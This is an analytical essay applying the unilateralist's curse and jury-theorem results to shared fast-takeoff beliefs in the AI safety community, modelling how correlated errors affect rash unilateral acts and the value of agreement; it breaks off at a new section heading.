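# Shared Fast-Takeoff Beliefs in the AI Safety Community and the Unilateralist's Curse

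## The unilateralist's curse, fast takeoff and the AI safety community

The unilateralist's curse is that when several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, harmful steps are taken too often, because whoever most overestimates a step's value takes it. The standard account is by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse applies readily to AI, where many people and organisations can each affect everyone else by, for example, publishing a dangerous result, funding a new laboratory or starting a large training run.

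Many of the people who worry most about such decisions also believe that AI will far surpass human experts within months of matching them. The usual model of the curse assumes that people make mistakes independently, but the mistakes of people who formed a belief from the same arguments, in the same places, may be correlated.

### A model with independent errors

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped from England. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can take or block a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think.

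Their model has N actors. The step has a true value V*, measured by its contribution to the common good and the same whoever takes it, but nobody knows what V* is. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an actor holds back only when their error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). All N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. So the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is

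1 − F(−V*)^N.

If the errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the formula gives these chances:

| Number of actors | Step worth −0.5 | Step worth −1 | Step worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

A lone actor facing a step worth −1 wrongly takes it 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one takes it is 49.9%, and with twenty, someone is nearly certain to take it, even though each is as careful as the lone actor.

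The problem in this model arises entirely because the highest estimate decides whether a step is taken. Nobody is selfish or biased towards action. The average of the five estimates is a fairly good guide to V*, but the highest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations too high. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize. Good steps have no matching problem, since one willing actor is enough to get them done. The bias reverses where any member can block a step, as with a veto on the United Nations Security Council. In that case the most pessimistic member decides, and good proposals fail too often.

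Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* as a remedy. In a unilateralist situation, actors who care about the common good should become less likely to act alone (or to block alone), enough that the surplus of mistaken acts would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But discussion takes time, the information is sometimes itself dangerous, and people who have heard all the same facts often still disagree.

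An actor can also discount their own estimate, as a shrewd bidder lowers a bid to avoid overpaying. They do this by estimating the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and held back, which is evidence that it is worth less. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. That is a large correction for a small group. With a threshold of 1 rather than 0, four actors take a step worth −1 only 9% of the time instead of 50%, and they still take a step worth +1 about 94% of the time.

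An actor can also keep their own opinion but defer to the group in what they do, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law or custom, call a vote, or, if nobody can communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. They held that discussion at the Asilomar conference the following February.

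Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the awkward objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better balance. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include people who were not in a position to act. That reply depends heavily on who gets a vote, including whether the electorate is one community or includes outsiders, meaning competent judges who did not form their beliefs from that community's sources and arguments.

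### Timelines and takeoff

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI far beyond them. People often confuse the two, but someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect a slow takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now hold this view, expecting powerful AI within a few years but thinking it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

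Definitions of a "fast" takeoff vary. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines a fast takeoff as one that takes days or even hours, and a slow one as one that takes months or years. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, from the community's main web forum, defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. The researcher Paul Christiano prefers an economic definition, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists alongside others. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even Cotra's "slow" takeoff ends in an unrecognisable world within years. Someone deciding whether to do something drastic needs to know whether there will be time to notice and correct a mistake, and by that test anything from days to a year or two is fast.

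The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will speed up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. They estimate that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's AI, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The loop has already begun, and they cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March.

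Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the quality of AI software, A, as growing at the rate dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant, λ is the return to extra research labour and β measures how fast the remaining ideas get harder. The growth rate rises over time only if r = λ/β is above 1. They rely on historical estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes about three quarters as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. However, in two of the three areas the 90% interval for r extends below 1, which would mean that progress slows over time.

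The main argument against a fast takeoff is that something other than research labour will limit progress. Research needs people or AI systems to think of experiments, and computing power to run them. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), show that the outcome depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power. If it can't, a million automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They add that the longest training runs take three months or more, and that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulators are slow. CeSIA makes a similar point about deployment, since only humans are allowed to provide some medical and legal services.

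Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, ran simulations over the uncertain inputs and got a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them. This figure is not the probability of a fast takeoff, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, and because an acceleration can sustain itself without compressing years of progress into months. The result depends heavily on one input, the rate at which AI research gets more output from the same computing power. The acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of values for that rate and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten, so a careful person could assign a fast takeoff a high or a low probability depending on which estimate they happen to trust. People who all trust the same estimate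 will make the same error if it is wrong.

### The people who share the belief

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI and who share forums, funders, events and reading. It is much smaller than the AI research field as a whole. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, traces the community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It finds that the community's ideas develop and spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, members now work across the technology industry, academia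 and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI. Much of the community developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the researchers who built it avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Not everyone who takes a fast takeoff seriously belongs to the AI safety community. The co-authors of Chan and colleagues include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and they claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. Some people inside the community go much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All six now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is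 a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by the evaluation organisation METR on how fast Anthropic was progressing. If the forecast is right, they say, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause AI development or substantially slow its pace. They are calling for collective action, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their response shows how directly a forecast can become a reason to act.

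### How the belief enters a decision

Consider an act that does good if a fast takeoff is imminent and harm if it isn't. Let p be the probability of an imminent takeoff, G the gain from acting if it comes and L the loss from acting if it doesn't. The expected value of the act is

V = pG − (1 − p)L.

Suppose G is 10 and L is 5. At p = 0.2, the act has an expected value of 2 − 4 = −2, so a sensible person doesn't do it. At p = 0.5, the expected value is 5 − 2.5 = +2.5, so the same person does it, though their values and other beliefs haven't changed. The sign changes at p = L/(G + L), which here is one third.

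If the right figure is 0.2 and five people consider the act, each with an independent standard normal error about its value, the table above gives an 11% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. If instead all five have picked up p = 0.5 from the same source, their estimates centre on +2.5 and each has a 99% chance of thinking the act worthwhile, so it no longer takes an outlier for someone to go ahead. Discussion would mostly reveal that they agree, and a majority would vote for the act.

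Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case with a single actor. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He had spoken up because he thought someone else was probably about to build a bomb, which did not require a change in his view of what a bomb could do.

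A belief in fast takeoff can support opposite actions, depending on a person's other beliefs, such as whether the resulting AI could be controlled, and by whom. Cotra sees a reason to race, because if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to get there can probably impose its will on everyone else. She also sees a reason to slow down, if doing so would give people a year or two to absorb one wave of change before the next arrives. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who fear falling behind may take or threaten pre-emptive action. A shared overestimate of p makes all three responses look better than they are, and there is no reason to think the resulting acts would cancel out. It also makes consultation seem too slow, because believers in fast takeoff think there is no time to share information and hold votes.

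In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the later article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) assume that actors' errors are independent, but they concede in a note that real actors are likely to have "non-independent information", which would call for a far more complex model. In another note they consider estimates that are typically too high, so that even a lone actor is likely to go wrong, and they set that problem aside as "unrelated to the curse". For a community with a common expectation of fast takeoff, that problem could be the larger one, because its members' errors may be shared.

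## Formal models: how shared error changes the chance of a rash act

In the standard model, correlated mistakes make the unilateralist's curse milder, in the sense that anyone is less likely to take a given harmful step. But they also make it more likely that most people will favour the step. Both results come from splitting each person's error into two parts.

### Shared and private error

Write the error of actor i as

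e_i = √ρ·C + √(1−ρ)·u_i.

C is the error shared by the whole group, and u_i is actor i's private error. Both follow independent standard normal distributions, so each actor's total error has a standard deviation of 1 whatever the value of ρ. The error correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the variance in the actors' errors that they share. When ρ = 0 their errors are independent, and when ρ = 1 their errors are identical. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses the same model, which is also standard in the study of credit risk.

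Take a step worth −1. For a given C, an actor holds back if their private error is no larger than (1 − √ρ·C)/√(1−ρ). The private errors are independent, so the formula of the basic model applies for each C, and averaging over the possible values of C gives

P(at least one acts) = 1 − E[Φ((1 − √ρ·C)/√(1−ρ))^N],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and E is the average over C. A vote works differently. In a very large group the private errors cancel out and the typical estimate is −1 + √ρ·C, so a majority wrongly approves whenever √ρ·C is above 1. The chance of that is Φ(−1/√ρ).

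| Error correlation ρ | At least one of 5 acts | At least one of 20 acts | Majority of a very large group approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 82% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 47% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Each actor is wrong 16% of the time in every row, so on average about three of the twenty want to act. Correlation only changes how the mistakes cluster. When errors are independent, a few actors nearly always overestimate the step enough to want to act, and they are nearly always in the minority. When errors are fully shared, all twenty want to act 16% of the time, and none do the rest of the time.

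Correlation protects less against lone actors as the group grows. Li and Hai prove that if one approval is enough and ρ is below 1, a large enough group approves everything, good or bad. This happens slowly, though. With half the variance shared, the chance of a wrong act reaches 96% at about a thousand actors, while twenty independent actors exceed that level.

A vote remains useful at moderate correlations. At ρ = 0.5 the majority of a large group is wrong 8% of the time, which is half the error rate of one person and far below the 65% chance that one of twenty acts alone. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces systematic bias if people's biases are "at least partially independent", and they note Krishna Ladha's result that some correlation between votes does no harm. The last column of the table shows how the benefit shrinks as ρ rises. At each ρ, adding voters can't bring the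 error below the large-group rate, because every new voter has the same C.

### When the shared error has already happened

The table averages over all possible values of C, which is appropriate for someone who knows that a group's members will think alike but not which way they will lean. Once a community holds a belief, its shared error has a single value, even if nobody knows what it is, and that error acts as a fixed bias.

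Suppose half the variance is shared and the step is again worth −1. The chance of a wrong act then depends heavily on the shared part of the error, √ρ·C:

| Everyone's estimate is | One actor acts | At least one of 5 acts | At least one of 20 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 too low | under 1% | 1% | 5% |
| correct on average | 8% | 34% | 81% |
| 1 too high | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 2 too high | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

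So the 41% for five actors in the first table is an average over very different situations. If everyone's estimate is one unit too high, the typical actor estimates the step's value at zero, and each has an even chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is then 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%.

A small mistake about takeoff can produce a shift of that size. The act considered earlier has a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, so overestimating the probability of an imminent takeoff by seven percentage points makes it look one unit better than it is.

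The distinction matters more for a belief that people use repeatedly. If a group made a fresh shared error about every decision, the overestimates and underestimates would balance out over the years, and the averages in the first table would describe its record well. But people who expect a fast takeoff rely on that belief when deciding what to publish, what to fund and whom to warn, so the same error affects all of these decisions. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point when they ask why unilateral action seems to have turned out well in history. If the outcomes of those actions were correlated, they write, "there might have in effect been a single bet" on the benefits of science and innovation, which happened to succeed.

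### Is this still the unilateralist's curse?

Bostrom and colleagues set aside a common upward bias as "unrelated to the curse". They are right about causes, since the curse can arise even when no one is biased.

One of their illustrations helps separate individual error from the curse. They imagine a rule that lets only the tallest person able to take the step decide whether to take it. Nobody would adopt this rule, and it does nothing about the tallest person's own errors, but it removes the curse completely because height is unrelated to optimism. With a step worth −1 and no bias, the tallest person errs 16% of the time at every value of ρ. The curse is the additional risk above that 16%. For twenty actors, it adds 81 percentage points at ρ = 0, about 50 at ρ = 0.5 and nothing at ρ = 1.

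If everyone's estimate is one unit too high, leaving the decision to the tallest of the five leads to a wrong act 50% of the time, up from 16% without the shared error. If all five are free to act, the chance rises to 97%. Shared error is therefore best treated as a separate problem that the curse makes worse. In this model, a community that has both problems and treats only the curse will still take the harmful step half the time.

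If everyone is instead too pessimistic about a step, having several people who can each take it may partly offset the bias, so that good steps get taken that a lone actor would have missed. Bostrom and colleagues think this may be rare. Still, whether a shared error is a reason for more restraint depends on the error's direction, which ρ does not measure.

### What a discount for optimism can correct

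Discounting one's own estimate looks like the most promising remedy for people who can't consult each other. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent when they calculate the thresholds, which are 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

Suppose two actors each take a step only if their estimate of its value exceeds a threshold T. An actor's threshold matters only when the other actor holds back, since otherwise the step happens anyway. The best T is therefore the estimate at which the step is worth zero on average, given that one actor's estimate is T and the other's is below T.

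With a shared error, both estimates contain the sum V* + √ρ·C, the true value plus the shared error. The other actor's restraint is evidence about that sum, but the actors cannot separate its two parts from their estimates. A high C inflates both estimates by the same amount. The discount protects the actors only against private error, which makes them misjudge the sum.

For two actors, the best threshold falls from 0.54 at ρ = 0 to about 0.39 at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at ρ = 1. For four, it falls from 1 to about 0.72 and then to zero. The threshold falls because there is less private error left to correct, so it would be a mistake for a community whose members think alike to treat this as permission to be bolder. At ρ = 1, the threshold is zero because the other actor always agrees and their agreement carries no information, which leaves the pair as fallible as one person.

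A higher threshold gives some protection against overestimates, whatever their source. If everyone's estimate is one unit too high, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that four actors take a step worth −1 from 94% to 50%, which is the chance for unbiased actors who don't discount at all. The discount offsets the shared error but leaves the curse uncorrected. The actors also wouldn't know to discount more, because the size of the correction depends on how many people could act and how much they disagree, and even a large shared error changes neither.

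Prior expectations can correct some of the error that discounting can't. Suppose drastic steps are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If errors were independent, a very large group could trust its average estimate and act whenever it was above zero. At ρ = 0.5, the group should act only if the average is above 0.5, and at ρ = 1 only if it is above 1, the same threshold a lone actor should use. So the more correlated a group's errors are, the more weight it should give to how such steps usually turn out, however many of its members agree. An outsider can also provide correction, because their error doesn't include C.

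### The first to decide

In all these calculations, people form their estimates once, at the same moment. In practice, they gather evidence over time, and some decide before others. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) examines how much to trust whoever decides first.

They model a group of identical, perfectly rational observers who must choose between two hypotheses, equally likely at the outset. At every step, with probability c, all of them see the same piece of evidence. Otherwise each sees a separate piece. Each observer updates by Bayes' rule, keeping a running total of the evidence as the logarithm of the odds between the hypotheses. When the total reaches a fixed level in either direction, the observer commits to the corresponding hypothesis for good. Nobody knows what the others have seen or decided, or which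 pieces of evidence were common. In the limit of many tiny observations, each total is a steady drift towards the truth plus noise. A fraction c of the noise variance is shared and the rest is private, as in the earlier split between shared and private error, but here the error accumulates over time.

A randomly chosen observer is as accurate as one working alone, for any c. The first observer to decide is less accurate whenever c is strictly between 0 and 1. This shortfall grows with the size of the group and is greatest when about half the evidence is common. Accuracy then rises almost steadily from the first observer to decide to the last, and the gap between early and late deciders can reach 20%, although they all required equally strong evidence and feel equally sure.

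When one person is convinced and the rest are not, the common evidence is more likely to be misleading. Misleading common evidence leads everyone towards the wrong answer, but the others' private evidence mostly points to the truth and keeps them undecided for longer. If the common evidence were right, their private evidence would mostly reinforce it, and more of them would have decided by now. Haste doesn't explain the effect, because with no common evidence the first decider is as accurate as anyone else, and as c rises towards one half the first decision comes later on average but is less accurate. If all the evidence is common, everyone decides together and the effect disappears.

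Stickler and colleagues derive an exact formula for the smallest case, which has two observers. Each piece of evidence is right 73% of the time, and each observer decides once one answer has two more pieces in its favour than the other. An observer working alone is then right 88% of the time. If the two share half their evidence, the formula gives the first to decide an 86% chance of being right. This loss of accuracy is small, and large losses occur only in larger groups.

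Stickler and colleagues found that a majority vote among the first fifth of the group to decide was only modestly more accurate than the first decider. Waiting for the vote took extra time, and when the group's evidence was partly shared, the majority could be less accurate than one person working alone. They suggest that weighting decisions by their order would work better, since an onlooker who sees the order should trust later decisions more.

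The unilateralist's curse selects the most optimistic person, whereas the harm in this result comes from selecting the first person to decide, who may reach either answer. The two effects combine if the first person convinced that drastic action is needed also takes it, which a belief that time is short encourages. Among people who have read the same arguments about fast takeoff, the first to be sure enough to act is probably a worse guide than a typical member.

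That "probably" depends on the observers being alike, though. Stickler and colleagues point out that observers with better information tend to decide early and may be more accurate than the rest. Someone who has seen unpublished results at an AI company could well be one of them. Observers in the model also can't see whether others have decided. A rational observer who noticed that everyone else was undecided would become more doubtful, which could shrink the effect. But Stickler and colleagues note that people often treat correlated information as independent, in which case the model may apply even to people who watch each other decide.

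### One approval or several

Economists studied the choice between individual and collective approval long before anyone named the unilateralist's curse. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compare two ways to organise people who screen projects. In a *polyarchy*, any one evaluator can approve a project, and a rejected project goes to another evaluator. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve the project. A polyarchy is therefore a unilateralist situation, although Sah and Stiglitz had markets in mind.

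If two evaluators independently approve a project with probability p each, the polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The polyarchy then approves 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad, while the hierarchy approves 64% of the good and 4% of the bad. Neither is better in general. With these error rates, the hierarchy does better if the total expected loss from bad projects exceeds the total expected gain from good ones. The case for requiring several approvals is strong when a bad step could be catastrophic, but as *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) puts it, a committee of fixed size that demands wider agreement approves fewer bad projects "only at the expense" of rejecting more good ones.

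Sah and Stiglitz also consider organisations that combine the two forms, for instance by requiring approval from at least one of two chains, each with two levels. With the same evaluators, this arrangement approves 87% of good projects and only 8% of bad ones, which beats a single evaluator on both counts. They conclude that by stacking enough such layers, an organisation could screen perfectly, however fallible its members, as long as their judgments are better than chance and it can afford all the evaluators.

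That conclusion relies on independent errors. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are fully shared, the chance that at least one belief is wrong falls from 36% to 20%, and the chance that both are wrong rises from 4% to 20%. If Sah and Stiglitz's evaluators fully share their errors, a polyarchy, a hierarchy and any stack of layers built from them all perform the same as one person. If the errors are only partly correlated, the stack still helps, but Li and Hai prove that no rule based on votes alone can bring the error to zero, however many people vote.

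Beaumaster and Schrater generalise the point. Correlated errors reduce expected harm when a further mistake does less damage once others have made one, and increase it when a further mistake does more. In the basic model of the curse, the first mistake does all the damage. Publishing the recipe for a pathogen is like that, since a second publication adds little. If twenty groups each consider starting a risky AI project and each project adds the same amount of danger, correlation makes no difference to the expected harm. If the danger grows faster than the number of projects, perhaps because rivals react to each other, correlation increases the expected harm even though it lowers the chance that anyone starts. The reassuring half of the first table therefore applies only to acts where the first one does all the damage.

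Real situations can mix the two. Beaumaster and Schrater tested their rule on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Shared errors reduced performance where the researchers expected damage to compound. They predicted that shared errors would help on balance in a version where one misstep can end the game, but the helpful and harmful effects cancelled out.

Li and Hai show that, for any given group, the best number of approvals to require never falls as wrong approvals become more harmful, but correlation can change what that number is. They tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged things such as whether a claim was supported or a program was correct. They used half the items to choose voting thresholds and the other half to test them. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by the harm of each kind of mistake, while assuming independence, lowered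 the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases and lowered the loss to 50.77. Most of the reduction came from accounting for the harm of each kind of mistake.

Li and Hai also find that unanimity can be a sign that something has misled everyone at once. In one of their examples, a committee of nine makes errors that are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, and approval by all nine is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval by eight. A community could be in this position if its members approve good plans for various reasons but bad plans mostly because of one persuasive argument.

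### From the models to a real community

These formal models don't give a value of ρ for beliefs about takeoff. For ordinary forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites work by Mannes and colleagues that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.77 between three language models. That would place ordinary forecasters near the second row of the first table. People who share forums, funders and reading could well be further down the table, but we can't yet measure how far, because that requires knowing the right answers about takeoff, and no takeoff has been observed.

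More expertise might not help as much as one would hope, either. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models infer what a teammate was doing. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three copies of the model all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. A larger share of the better model's mistakes were common to all the copies. They found a milder version of this pattern in people, though in tasks far simpler than forecasting the course of AI.

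The models also have a fixed group of people who can act. But people choose jobs partly because of their beliefs, and someone who expects a fast takeoff is more likely to end up at an AI company or a safety organisation where a drastic step is possible. The errors of those who can act would then be too high on average, even if the errors of everyone who considered the question were not. Bostrom and colleagues note the reverse when they discuss who should vote. People who thought a step was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to take it, so a vote among those still able to take it would exclude them.

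The largest gap in the model is that it defines C as an error. In the equations the true value is known, so a shared mistake is easy to identify. To an outside observer, a group whose members have all made the same mistake looks like one whose members have all found the same good argument, because in both cases the estimates are close together and discussion produces little disagreement. A high correlation between people's opinions is therefore not evidence that they are wrong, but the number of people who agree is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

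## Arguments about testimony: what agreement among dependent judges is worth

The number of people who hold a belief is evidence for it only to the extent that they could have erred independently. The classical argument for trusting a belief because many people hold it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group's typical judgment rather than its most optimistic one, and Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the theorem's obverse.

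### Condorcet's theorem and common causes

Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, in a group of eleven 92%, and in a group of 101 more than 99.99%.

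The theorem needs independence because independent voters tend to make their mistakes on different questions. In a large group of independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, about 70% will be right on any given question, which is a comfortable majority. But if the voters are all right on the same seven questions out of ten and all wrong on the other three, each is still right 70% of the time, and the majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

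Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls assuming that it does a "tempting mistake", because jurors who vote in secret may still have heard the same lying witness. People can also share concepts, methods and hypotheses that lead them to the same error. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) adds causes unrelated to the question, such as sunny weather that makes every juror more lenient.

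In 2004 Franz Dietrich and Christian List modelled a jury whose members all see the same evidence. As Braha and de Aguiar (2026) explain in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, enlarging such a jury can't make its verdict more reliable than the evidence. If one case in ten has evidence that would mislead even an ideal juror, a jury of a million competent people will be wrong in about one case in ten.

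In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) show that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are almost never justified together. Independence is plausible only within a particular case, where we hold fixed everything that all the jurors saw, so that any remaining errors are private. But competence, meaning that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, is plausible only across a wide range of cases, because the shared evidence in a particular case can mislead everyone. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the CCTV footage. Given that footage, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger jury is more likely to convict.

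Dietrich and Spiekermann repair the Condorcet jury theorem by assuming only that shared circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

This matters here because takeoff is a single case. Everyone in the AI safety community is judging the same question under much the same circumstances, and one more person believing in a fast takeoff can't show whether those circumstances are helpful or misleading.

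### The effective number of judges

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a dependent group is worth. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair has error correlation ρ, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from splitting each judge's error into a shared and a private part, as before. Let each error have variance 1, of which ρ is shared. Averaging n estimates divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the average has error variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. The average of m independent judges has error variance 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

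| Error correlation ρ | 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, a hundred or even a million judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low".

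Researchers can measure the effective number of judges directly when they know the right answers, as they do for some panels of AI models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

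Unanimity is much less reassuring when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong once in about 20 million questions. In simulations, all 14 were wrong once in about 2,000 questions when the correlation between their underlying errors was 0.2, and once in about 66 when it was 0.5.

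In the same model with ρ = 0.5, all 14 advisers are right on about 20% of questions, and a unanimous panel is wrong about 7% of the time. That is much better than one adviser, who is wrong 30% of the time, but only about as good as three independent advisers who agree.

### How much dependence a majority can bear

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can tolerate some correlation between votes. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state the theorem in *More, better or different?* It gives a minimum for the majority's reliability that depends only on the voters' average competence and on how strongly their votes correlate in pairs. Let r be the correlation between any two voters' being right. For a very large group, the minimum is

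(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + r·p(1 − p)].

This minimum is higher than p, the reliability of one voter, only if r is below ((p − ½)/p)². That limit is about 0.08 for voters who are right 70% of the time and about 0.20 for those who are right 90% of the time.

These limits look very strict, but Arrhenius and Markström point out that majorities often do better than the theorem guarantees. In the model with normally distributed errors, for example, if each voter is right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.5, the majority of a very large group is right 77% of the time. That is better than one voter but slightly worse than a majority of three independent voters.

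But in one realistic case the limit is exact. Suppose each member of a large group copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, and that everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − π) × 0.7, which is above one half if π is below 29%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) derives a limit for this kind of copying that agrees with this figure. Below 29%, the majority overrules a mistaken leader and is almost always right. Above it, the majority follows the leader and is right 70% of the time. At 29%, the correlation between two followers' votes is 0.29², or about 0.08, which is Ladha's limit.

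So a moderate amount of deference may do no harm, while slightly more may cancel the whole benefit of having many judges. No single level of correlation is safe in every case. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that many different voting patterns are consistent with the same competence and pairwise correlations. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which the majority of three advisers with strongly correlated votes is right 80% of the time, against 78% for three independent advisers, because exactly two of the correlated advisers are seldom wrong together.

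The value of agreement also depends on who influences whom. If a hundred people form twenty cliques of five, and the members of each clique always agree, the group is still worth twenty independent judges, but it is worth only one if everyone follows the same writer. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations of voting on social networks, networks dominated by a few hubs produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks in which people were influenced mainly by their neighbours. A community that gets its arguments about takeoff from a few widely read forums and authors is closer to a hub-dominated network.

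### Whether followers add anything

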